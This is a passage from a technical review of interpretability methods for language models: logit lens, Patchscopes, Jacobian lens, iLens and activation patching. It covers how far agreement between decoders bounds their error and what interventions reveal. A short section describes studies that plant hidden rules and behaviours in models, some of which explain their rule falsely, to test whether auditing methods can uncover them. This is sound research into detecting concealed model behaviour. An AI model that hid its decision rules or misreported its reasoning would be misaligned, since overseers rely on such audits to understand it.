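If the middle-layer pattern holds elsewhere, combining the methods is unlikely to help. When the logit lens detects nothing that Patchscopes misses, accepting a reading from either method gives the same result as using Patchscopes alone, and requiring both gives the same result as using the logit lens alone. The pattern does not hold for the typo scores in the iLens benchmark. It may be typical of final answers, which are easy for Patchscopes to produce because the model is about to output them.

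The logit lens agreed much more closely with the tuned lens, on at least 99.2% of steps in each of four combinations of model and question set. This could mean that two methods from the same family make the same errors, or again that both usually find nothing. Vocabulary lenses agreed less well in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), which measured the strength of a signal at each token with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens in two models. The rank correlations between the two lenses were only 0.32 to 0.60, so the signal was strongest at different tokens depending on the lens.

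### Words that the vocabulary splits

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) used both methods to study how a model recognises a word split into several tokens. The experimenter can be unusually confident about what the hidden state should contain, because it is the word in the text. The main results are for Llama 2 7B.

The logit lens experiment used single-token words that were split artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and tested whether the whole word could be decoded from the hidden state at the last piece. Because the target was the current word and not the next one, the state was compared with the input embeddings instead of the unembedding matrix, as in the embedding lens. The original word ranked first in at least one layer for 93.2% of the split words, and accuracy at a single layer peaked at more than 80% around layer 15. When a typo caused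 the split, the original word ranked first in at least one layer for 66% of the words, and accuracy at a single layer peaked at about 40%.

This approach cannot work for words that have no token of their own, such as "unhappiness", which Llama 2 splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes with the inspection prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". The model repeated 77.4% of the words correctly from the hidden state of at least one layer. Accuracy was highest, at about 64%, for states in layers 5 to 7.

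The methods complement each other here, but the two percentages are for different words, so we can't tell from them whether the methods miss the same words. The difference in depth is hard to interpret for the same reason. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words Patchscopes never recovered may be missing from the model's internal vocabulary. But the hidden states may have represented some of those words and Patchscopes missed them.

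The artificially split words would make a good test of whether the two methods miss the same words. Each has a token that the logit lens can return, and Patchscopes could be used to prompt the model to repeat the word. A researcher could then count the words that both methods miss at a given layer, and use states from other words to measure false detections.

Kaplan and colleagues also provide some of the missing evidence on sublayer updates, because their typo experiment projected MLP updates as well as hidden states. The correct word ranked first in at least one update for 70% of the words, compared with 66% for hidden states, and it usually appeared a few layers earlier in the updates than in the hidden states. The experiment did not include Patchscopes, so it does not compare the two methods.

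They then removed the updates whose projections showed the whole word, about 5% of the layers' updates. The logit lens had found the word in the hidden state 85% of the time, and this fell to 18%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because the hidden state is a sum that includes those updates. A second test avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. With country names split in two, the model named the correct capital 88% of the time. This fell to 41% when they removed the updates showing the country's name, and to 74% when they removed the same number at random.

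### Models with planted content

In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues test interpretability methods on 720 models that they trained to follow hidden rules. Each model is a fine-tuned copy of Gemma 2 2B that receives ten pieces of information and answers yes or no. For example, one might decide whether to buy a car based on details such as its brand, colour and year. Each rule is a small decision tree that uses only one to four of the ten pieces of information. A separate language model receives ten of the trained model's decisions and the output of one interpretability method, then tries to predict the trained model's other decisions.

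Some of the trained models in Pando explain their rule correctly when asked, and for these, asking works at least as well as any method that uses the model's internals. For models that gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each field affects the output, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. The main comparison doesn't include Patchscopes, so we can't tell from Pando whether it would fail on the same models as the logit lens.

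Zhong and colleagues found that methods like the logit lens mostly reflected which fields were present and what values they had, rather than which fields decided the answer. For example, "red" is a correct reading for a red car even if the rule ignores colour. This is probably why the logit lens failed, rather than because its readings were false. Patchscopes could easily have the same problem, so the two methods could agree on a state's content without revealing the rule.

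Planted rules also provide an incomplete answer key, because the experimenter knows which fields determine the output but not which layer represents each field, or in what form. The result can depend on the training as well. When *How to train your model organism* (2026) retrained one Pando model in a way that better preserved its general abilities, the accuracy of rules recovered with the logit lens rose from 0.56 to 0.76, and the car's brand became more prominent in the readings. This was a single case study, but *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which applies the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to models with planted behaviours, likewise concludes that interpretability depends strongly on how the model was trained. Testing whether the two methods fail on the same cases would therefore require running both on the same trained models and repeating the comparison across several kinds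 of training.

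## When does agreement between two methods bound their error?

Knowing every case where two methods agree is not enough to determine how often they are wrong, because they could be making the same mistakes. Agreement can bound their error only if researchers also know something else, such as how often both methods are wrong at once. Researchers in medicine, psychology and software engineering have long faced the same problem when they have no correct answers to check their tests against.

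### Disagreement sets a floor under error

Take a yes/no claim about a hidden state, such as "this state represents Lennon", and two methods, A and B, that both answer it for the same set of states. Let a be the share of states on which A is wrong, b the share on which B is wrong, J the share on which both are wrong, and D the share on which they disagree. With only two possible answers, the methods disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. Only A is wrong on a − J of the states, and only B on b − J, so

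D = (a − J) + (b − J)

and therefore

a + b = D + 2J

The two methods' error rates add up to the disagreement rate plus twice the rate at which both are wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) uses the same identity, written in terms of agreement, to estimate how often classifiers err.

Running both methods is enough to measure D, but measuring J also requires an answer key. Since J cannot be negative, a + b is at least D. If two methods disagree on 30% of states, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. Agreement gives no upper bound on error, because two methods that agree on every state could both be wrong every time, and we could not tell from their outputs alone. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, prove a version of this for statements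 that two readers both accept as true: without labels or further assumptions, all of those statements could be false.

The identity also requires that both methods test the same claim about the same vector. If A tests whether a state represents Lennon and B tests whether an update promotes "Yoko", their results can differ and both be correct.

### An invented example

Suppose 400 of 1,000 hidden states hold some content. Method A detects it in 60% of those states and falsely detects it in 10% of the other 600. Method B detects it in 50% and falsely detects it in 5%.

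How often both methods are right or wrong together depends on how much their errors overlap. The first case in the table is *independent* errors, where A's answer doesn't help predict B's once we know whether a state holds the content. In the second case, A makes a false detection on every state where B does.

| | Content present (400) | Content absent (600) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detects | 240 | 60 | 300 |
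| B detects | 200 | 30 | 230 |
| Independent: both detect | 120 | 3 | 123 |
| Independent: at least one detects | 320 | 87 | 407 |
| Overlapping: both detect | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Overlapping: at least one detects | 320 | 60 | 380 |

If the two methods' errors are independent, they are right in 120 of the 123 cases (97.6%) where both detect the content. Taken separately, A's detections are right 80% of the time and B's 87%.

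Counting a state whenever either method detects something gives 40.7%, which is above the true 40% because the 87 false detections outnumber the 80 states that both methods miss. The combined count is therefore not a valid lower bound here, although each method's own count is (30% for A and 23% for B).

If B's false detections all coincide with A's, joint detections are right only 80% of the time, which is worse than trusting B alone, although neither method has become less accurate. Their disagreement rate also falls from 28.4% to 23%, so a researcher who saw only the outputs would see the methods agree more often when their joint detections are less reliable.

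A's agreement makes B's detections more trustworthy only if A agrees with a smaller share of B's false detections than of B's true ones. A agrees with 120 of B's 200 true detections, or 60%, so agreement helps only if A agrees with fewer than 18 of the 30 false ones.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

The overlap between two methods can also give an estimate of how much content both have missed. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If B detects the same share of the states that A detected as it does of all the states with the content, then

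total = (A's count × B's count) / (count detected by both)

Using only the true detections in the independent case, this gives 240 × 200 / 120 = 400, which is exactly right.

The formula assumes that neither method makes false detections. With the counts a researcher would observe, it gives 300 × 230 / 123 = 561, which is 40% too high. False detections inflate both counts in the numerator, but the two methods rarely make the same ones, so they add little to the denominator.

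The estimate also assumes that the states A finds are no easier for B than the rest. Suppose 200 of the 400 states are easy, with A detecting 90% and B 80%, and the other 200 are hard, with A detecting 30% and B 20%. The totals are still 240 and 200, and within each group the methods succeed independently. But the two methods now overlap on 144 easy states and 12 hard ones, so the estimate from true detections drops to 308. Decoders probably behave similarly, since a strongly represented Lennon should be easier for any method to find. Shared difficulty lowers the estimate and false detections raise it, so without more information it is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

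### Calculating error rates by assuming independence

Under certain assumptions, we can estimate two methods' error rates without knowing the true answers. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to do this for two medical tests given to two populations. The six unknowns are each test's false-positive and false-negative rates and the share of each population that has the disease. Each population supplies four counts (both tests positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, both negative). Since the counts must add up to the number of people tested, they give three independent equations per population, or six in total. Solving them requires that the disease is more common in one population than in the other, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the two tests' errors are independent given whether a person has the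 disease.

Hui and Walter applied this model to two tuberculosis tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a study in a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated false-negative rates were 3.4% and 3.1%. Separate data on 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had given similar rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Independence is less obvious for the Mantoux and the Tine, because both are skin tests and a patient might fail to react to both for the same reason. The model has six unknowns and six free counts, so no data are left over to check whether the tests' errors are independent.

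For decoders, the two populations might be hidden states from early and middle layers, which should differ in how often they encode Lennon. But the logit lens is much less accurate on early layers, so its error rates would differ too. Comparing famous performers with obscure ones has a similar problem, because Patchscopes describes famous entities more accurately.

Platanios and colleagues use a third method instead of a second population. One of their applications is a system that learns categories such as "city" from separate kinds of evidence, for instance a name's spelling (it ends in "burgh") and the words around it ("mayor of"). If the errors of methods A, B and C are independent across all cases and each method is better than chance, then

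(1 − 2a)² = (1 − 2D_AB)(1 − 2D_AC) / (1 − 2D_BC)

where D_AB is the disagreement rate between A and B, and so on. Three methods that are each wrong 20% of the time will disagree in pairs 32% of the time, and the formula correctly returns 20% for each.

Now suppose that A and B make identical errors while C's remain independent of theirs. A and B never disagree, and each still disagrees with C 32% of the time, so the formula gives A and B an error rate of 0% and C one of 32%. This could easily happen if a researcher added the tuned lens to a comparison of the logit lens and Patchscopes. The two lenses are so closely related that they would agree almost all the time, which would make Patchscopes look worse than it is.

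The formula can fail even in the first version of the invented example, where the errors are independent given the content. Both methods miss content more often than they report it when it is absent, so their errors cluster on the 400 states that contain it. They are both wrong on 8.3% of states, but multiplying their error rates (22% and 23%) gives 5.1%. Someone who assumed equal error rates and independence across all states would infer from the 28.4% disagreement rate that each method is wrong only 17% of the time.

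Platanios and colleagues acknowledge that errors are usually not independent. Their more general procedure selects, from all the error rates that fit the observed agreement, the ones that make the errors as independent as possible. On two real datasets, its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true error rates. However, N methods always leave N more unknowns than equations. With two methods, there are three unknowns and one equation, so the estimate depends mostly on the preference for independence. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, derived an upper bound on error from the agreement between two classifiers, but according to Platanios and colleagues, that result also assumes independent errors.

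### How often do separate methods make the same mistakes?

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate people would fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals call for launching an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

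Of the versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. Around half of the faults involved at least two versions. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Two forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, and whenever one of their programs failed because of this, so did the other. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also criticise engineers' practice of running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever they match, which closely resembles checking one decoder against another.

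Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open-weight language models to judge whether statements were true, either from the model's own yes/no output or from a linear probe on its hidden states. Pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false statements when judged by their outputs and 9.1% when judged by probes. The probes did better because they were individually more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs (0.28 compared with 0.25), and when the better of two probes was wrong, the other disagreed only about 40% of the time.

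Their formula for the rate of shared false detections makes it possible to apply this correlation to the invented example. If the two methods' false-detection rates are f and g and the correlation between their false detections is ρ, the shared rate is

fg + ρ √( f(1 − f) g(1 − g) )

With rates of 10% and 5%, the shared rate is 0.5% if ρ is 0 and peaks at 5% when ρ is about 0.69. If ρ is 0.28, the shared rate is 2.3%, or 14 of the 600 states without the content. Joint detections would then be right about 90% of the time, only slightly better than B's 87%. However, Gorbett and colleagues compared probes on different models, so the correlation between two decoders on the same model could be higher or lower.

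Two decoders that choose from tens of thousands of words can still return the same wrong one more often than chance, because wrong answers aren't spread evenly over the vocabulary. Language models tend to be wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on *HELM*, a collection of language-model tests, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

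### How different are the two decoders?

The psychology paper *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats independence between methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods shows that a measurement gives the same result when repeated (*reliability*), while agreement between very different methods is evidence that it measures what it is supposed to measure (*validity*).

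Sublayer projection and Patchscopes are only partly independent. Both read vectors from the same model and use the same unembedding matrix. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that projection is a special case of Patchscopes, so the Patchscopes settings determine how different the two methods are. Inserting the state at an early layer leaves many layers to process it before the readout. When the state is inserted at the last layer, agreement on the same vector mostly shows that the same calculation gives the same answer twice. Nearly all the late-layer detections of Lennon at "Imagine" in Llama 2 13B came from last-layer insertion.

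Even at early insertion layers, the two methods could share some false detections. Both may favor a common name, because the second run in Patchscopes is more likely to generate it and, in models such as Pythia, the LayerNorm bias adds a fixed amount to its score in vocabulary projection.

Campbell and Fiske test for such shared tendencies by measuring several traits with several methods. In one of their examples, from a 1930s study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only at 0.13 with the child's courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings evidently reflected the raters' general opinion of the child more than the child's courtesy. To apply the test to decoders, one would score each state for Lennon, Bowie and other performers with both methods. Patchscopes' score for Lennon should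 then track projection's score for Lennon much more closely than it tracks either method's score for Bowie.

### Does using several techniques ease the concern?

The strongest argument for this defence by Biran and colleagues is that the two decoders err for different reasons. Projection misses content that the unembedding matrix cannot decode, while Patchscopes may add facts in its second run. Suppose Patchscopes decodes Lennon at "is", and projecting a sublayer update at the same position and layer also ranks Lennon's name first. Facts added during the second run could explain the Patchscopes result but not the projection result.

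This argument works only where both methods test the same claim. The two-hop study met that condition only in its search for the bridge entity at "is", where it pooled both methods' detections with those from attention knockout and did not report how often the two decoders agreed. Even in that test, Patchscopes decoded whole states and projection decoded single updates. If an earlier layer added Lennon to the state, the current layer's update can lack him, so the two methods can disagree when both are correct.

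Biran and colleagues might reply that different methods can support the same overall account without confirming each other's individual readings. If each stage of the proposed sequence appears where the account predicts, that is some evidence for the account.

The weakness of this reply is that the study often measured different stages with different methods. For example, Patchscopes detected the answer entity in earlier layers than those where projection detected the output being promoted, but this order could arise just because the two methods work well at different depths. The main comparison, between Lennon at "Imagine" and Ono at "is", avoids this problem because both were measured with Patchscopes, but this also means that projection provides no evidence for it.

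To support the defence, researchers would have to run both decoders on the same claim and publish how often both, one or neither detected the content. They would also need evidence that projection agrees with a larger share of Patchscopes' true detections than of its false ones.

### Are the results lower bounds?

A single decoder's results can plausibly be defended as lower bounds if it misses a lot and rarely detects content that isn't there. Patchscopes, for example, failed to find the answer entity in many states that must have favoured it. In the invented example, A's count stays below the true count even though A makes false detections in 10% of the states without the content.

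How many false detections this defence can tolerate depends on the reported share r and on the decoder's *sensitivity* s, the share of states with the content in which it detects that content. The reported share is a lower bound only if the false-detection rate f satisfies

f ≤ r(1 − s) / (1 − r)

For Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 46% of correctly answered questions. Its sensitivity for bridge entities is unknown, but it found the answer entity at "is" in 74% of those questions, which can serve as a rough substitute. At that sensitivity, 46% is a lower bound on the share of these questions where the states at "Imagine" hold the bridge entity, provided Patchscopes names the entity in no more than 22% of the questions where they do not.

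The search produced 3,072 texts per question. If the texts were independent, one false mention in about 12,000 texts would be enough to bring the false-detection rate to 22%. Texts from neighbouring layers are probably similar, so reaching 22% would probably take more frequent false mentions, but nobody has measured the false-detection rate on these questions. The allowed rate is lower when Patchscopes finds the bridge entity in fewer questions. In the incorrect set, Patchscopes found it at "is" in 25% of questions for the same model, and the same calculation allows a false-detection rate of only 9%.

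Pooling methods makes the lower bound harder to defend, even though it is meant to make the findings more secure. Each added method brings its own false detections, and in the invented example these push the combined count above the true count.

Even a valid lower bound would not be enough for the study. A's count of 300 is below the true count of 400, but 60 of its detections are still wrong. Lower bounds also can't show which of two shares is larger. For Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at "is" in 37% of the questions the model answered correctly and 25% of those it answered incorrectly. If both figures are only lower bounds, the true share could still be higher for the incorrect answers.

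The study's main conclusions are about the layer at which each entity first appears, and a lower bound on how often an entity appears does not bound that layer. False detections can make the measured layer too early and missed detections can make it too late, so the study's average layers could be wrong in either direction even if every reported percentage were a true lower bound.

### What data would give a bound?

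The most useful missing figure is how often both decoders detect content that is known to be absent. A researcher could measure this by extending the mismatched-question control, suggested earlier for Patchscopes alone, to run both decoders on the same mismatched states and count the joint detections. Testing each decoder separately would not be enough, because two decoders with low false-detection rates may still make their false detections on the same states.

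If 300 such states produce no joint detections, the true joint rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If both decoders detect the expected content in 12.3% of the real states, as in the independent version of the invented example, at most 1 / 12.3, or about 8%, of those joint detections are false. This bound holds even if the decoders' errors are correlated, provided that the unrelated states resemble the real states that lack the content and that the researcher fixes the layers, prompts and number of samples in advance. In the overlapping version, the same test would produce about 15 joint detections in 300 states, so the true joint rate could be as high as about 7.6%. Both decoders detect the content in 15% of the real states in that version, so up to about half of those joint detections could be false.

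To limit the total error, one also needs states that are known to hold the content, such as those for words that researchers have deliberately split into pieces. These show how often both decoders miss it. The overall rate J cannot exceed the larger of the joint-miss rate and the joint-false-detection rate, so

a + b ≤ D + 2 × (the larger of the two joint rates)

In the independent example, each method misses 20% of the content, and the ceiling is 28.4% + 40% = 68.4%, compared with a true total of 45%. The ceiling is loose because it allows for every state holding the content. Knowing roughly how many states do would tighten it.

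Logical constraints can expose some shared errors without labels. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) use the fact that at least one classifier must be wrong when the outputs contradict each other. Gorbett and colleagues extend this to shared errors by using pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two readers each label both statements as true, they must share an error. But this check cannot detect cases where both readers label the false statement as true and the true one as false. On three of the datasets, it detected only 5% to 39% of the false statements that both probes labeled as true.

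The claims in each pair must also be mutually exclusive, which is hard to guarantee for the content of hidden states. "The subject is singular" and "the subject is plural" would work for many sentences, but "the state represents Lennon" and "the state represents Bowie" could both be true, because one vector can represent both people.

Biran and colleagues have released their code and dataset, so other researchers could collect most of these figures for the original questions. They would need to apply both decoders to the same vectors, either whole states or updates.

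## What can changing a hidden state show that reading it cannot?

Two decoders can correctly agree on a concept that the model never uses. For example, projection and Patchscopes could both return "Lennon" at "Imagine" even if the model reaches Yoko Ono by a shortcut that doesn't involve him. An *intervention* tests whether the model uses the concept by changing the hidden state and letting the rest of the model run. If replacing Lennon with David Bowie in the state changes the output from "Yoko" to the name of Bowie's wife, later layers must respond to the part of the state that changed.

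*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example of a lens correctly reading information that the model uses for only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language. The Jacobian lens returned the language's name about equally often whatever the task. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states. Claude now said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted partway through. The results were similar across eight passages.

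Continuing in Spanish requires some information about the language, so the result applies only to the direction that the lens labels "Spanish". Other parts of the state probably carry that information for this task.

### Projection and patching on multiple-choice questions

*Activation patching*, the most common intervention, copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another run at the same layer and position. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) paired it with vocabulary projection in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* to study how models answer multiple-choice questions. In one deliberately easy task, the prompt contained a statement that corn is yellow, a question about the colour of corn, and four colours labelled A to D.

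Researchers prepared versions of each multiple-choice question that differed only in where the correct answer appeared, so the correct letter might be A in one version and B in another. They ran the model on the B version, saved the hidden state at the last token after a given layer, and inserted it into a run on the A version. If the output changed from A to B, the state after that layer was enough to determine the letter.

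In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, inserting states from before layer 24 did not change the predicted letter on the colour questions, but inserting the state from just after layer 24 changed it, and later layers did not undo the change. On a harder set of questions, patching individual attention heads traced the effect at layer 24 to a single head.

Projection pointed to later layers, because the score of the correct letter rose most at layers 26 and 29. Projecting the sublayer updates separately showed that MLPs raised all four letters, while attention sublayers in layers 26, 27 and 29 favoured the correct one. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer contributed noticeably. Patching showed that layer 24 was important, which projection alone would have missed, but patching alone would not have shown how later layers turned that layer's information into a high score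 for one letter.

Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this conversion takes a couple of layers. In another of their experiments, they patched between a prompt with lettered options and one with numbered options, keeping the correct answer in the same place, and the decisive layer was 29. Layer 24 may therefore encode the answer's position in the list, and layer 29 its symbol. A direction that represents "the third option" need not align with the unembedding row for "C", so projection could easily miss it.

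An early state can raise a token's eventual score in a form that projection does not decode, so they call negative projection results in earlier layers "uninformative".

A negative patching result is also ambiguous. After researchers insert an early state, layer 24 can still attend to the original question and overwrite the inserted information with the original answer's position. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore say that earlier layers either contributed nothing or were overridden. Patching a whole state also transfers everything in it that differs between the two runs, so it can show that the state affects the output without showing which information is responsible. To test a decoded word, researchers have to edit only the part of the state that the decoder associates with that word.

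### Swapping one concept for another

The Jacobian lens associates each vocabulary token with a direction in the hidden state. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each direction a state contains and exchange the two amounts. With the two directions as the columns of a matrix V, the amounts and the edited state are

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V and c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edited state contains 1 and 5. The part of the state at right angles to both directions stays the same.

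For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the hidden states at every token changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top output changed to the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

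The direction for "ant" might have contained some of the direction for "6", so the swap could have inserted the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the first swap had inserted the answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed "8". This is better evidence of order than the first layer at which a decoder finds a word, because a single false detection cannot produce this result.

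They also tested whether the lens had found the part of the state that matters for the answer. For 90 two-hop questions, they built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it. They split each representation into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers.

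Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one swap works for several questions. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 types of question, the intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps failed more often where the lens had found little of the original concept. Swaps of number words did poorly, and the researchers could not tell whether the model handles small numbers through a different mechanism or represents them in directions that the lens does not capture.

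### Editing with iLens

Banayeeanzade and colleagues use iLens to compute a new edit for each prompt. They extend its isolated path from the edited state to the end of the prompt, and calculate how a small change in the state would affect the log-odds S of a chosen word as the next token. With g for the gradient of S, the edit is approximately

h′ = h + g (S* − S) / |g|²

This is the smallest change that would bring the log-odds to a target S* if the path were linear. To replace a concept, they first aim for a 1% probability of the old word, then a 99% probability of the new one. They insert the edited state into an ordinary run of the model, with no mask and no damping of late layers, because success on the isolated path would show only that the edit met the objective it was computed to meet.

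They compute the score by taking the change in how often the new word is among the ten most likely outputs, subtracting the corresponding change for the old word, and halving the difference. They edit one layer at a time and average over layers. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, in percentage points.

| Task | Jacobian-lens swap | Jacobian lens with gradient edit | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|
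| Two-hop questions | 14.2 | 26.1 | 47.1 |
| Reporting a chosen item | 0.7 | 4.7 | 20.2 |
| Several questions about one concept | 4.1 | 10.2 | 26.3 |
| Detecting an inserted thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Average | 4.7 | 10.2 | 27.9 |

The swap's result of 14.2 can't be compared with its 54% to 70% success rate on Claude, because Gurnee and colleagues edited every token and scored only the top answer in their Claude tests.

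The lead of iLens only partly reflects better reading of hidden states. iLens computes its gradient at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, while the gradient edit based on the Jacobian lens uses the position of the edited state. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues moved the iLens objective to the edited position, its edits became less effective on all four tasks. An edit that directly targets an output word can also succeed without using the model's reasoning. For example, an edit meant to insert "ant" can make "ant" a more likely output without making the model work out how many legs an ant has. The change in the answer from 8 to 6 is stronger evidence that an edit affected the model's reasoning, because the swap targeted neither number.

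### What a successful edit establishes

Successfully replacing "spider" with "ant" supports the lens's label for the inserted *direction*, because later layers responded to it as they would to an ant, using facts that the lens did not supply. Neither decoder can establish this by reading the state.

Getting the answer 6 after swapping "spider" for "ant" is weaker evidence that the original state contained "spider". If the decoder had falsely reported a spider, inserting "ant" might still produce 6. The swap offers some protection against this error because it changes little when the state contains neither direction. An edit that aims for a fixed probability of 99% lacks this protection, since it changes the state whatever it held before. A more direct test is to remove "spider" without inserting anything and check whether this damages the answer more than removing an animal that the decoder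 did not find.

A successful edit also does not show that the model ordinarily reaches its answer this way. That conclusion requires that the model process the edited state normally.

### States the model never produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an edit can produce a state outside the natural range. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and an edit combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). Both original states lie on the disc's edge, but the result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the centre and so falls outside the disc. In real models, three common intervention methods produced states whose distribution differed measurably from that of natural states.

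Such a difference can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But Grant and colleagues also built examples in which an unnatural state activated a hidden pathway that produced the expected answer. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model uses a mechanism that it does not use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off revealed which successful edits had depended on them. Distance from the nearest natural state did not help to identify these edits. On a task about "he" and "she", it scored below 0.5 (chance) in every model, because the edits that depended on the pathways tended to be closer to natural states than the others.

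A better test restricts the activity of later neurons to the range seen in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on activity outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of edit on subject–verb agreement, although Liu and Chen had barred that edit from using the genuine direction. The test is unreliable when each neuron stays within its usual range but their combination is unusual, so the low figures do not rule out hidden pathways.

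### An edit through a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a small example of how an edit can work through an unused route. A network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output equals x and comes entirely from h₃. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, though it would affect the output if it were not.

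If we copy the state for input 5 into the state for input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0), the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying h₃ would give the same output, but this edit leaves h₃ unchanged and uses variation in h₁ to activate h₂.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then hands someone a bottle of milk, the model names Mary as the recipient. They trained a direction in the eighth layer's MLP activations so that copying along it would make the model treat the names as if their order were reversed. This reduced the lead of the correct name by 46.7% on average, but copying the MLP's entire activation increased the lead by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They concluded that most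 of the effect came from a normally dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same removal test to h₃ in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the faithful direction. Only 20% of its effect remained, so the output moved from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. The correct explanation therefore fails the test too. Wu and colleagues argue that natural variation often includes components that the next layer ignores, and that this is a fact about the network's geometry. They also note that the GPT-2 edit changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure.

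The first objection is strong against the removal test, but it does not explain why part of the MLP's activation would have a large effect when the whole has almost none in that direction. On the second objection, Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that consistently removes half of the lead matters even if it seldom changes the answer alone.

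*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general explanation for such excesses. If a state is divided into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. In the small network they add up exactly. Copying along (1, 1, 0) changes the output by +4, copying along (1, −1, 0) by −4, and copying h₃ by +4, which total the +4 effect of copying the whole state. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction, and training a direction to have a large effect selects for such parts.

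In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a learned direction in the last hidden state of a small Qwen model had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, rather than to maximise the effect, removed most of the excess. They therefore recommend comparing any learned edit with whole-state patching. The same comparison would be useful for iLens, because its 99% target may be far above the probability that a natural change of prompt would produce.

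Jacobian-lens swaps seem less exposed to this problem because their directions come from averages over other prompts, not from training on the swap. They also act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider edits less prone to using dormant pathways. The direction they trained in GPT-2's residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the removal test. In the MLP, by contrast, the output matrix maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero.

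### When a real effect stays hidden

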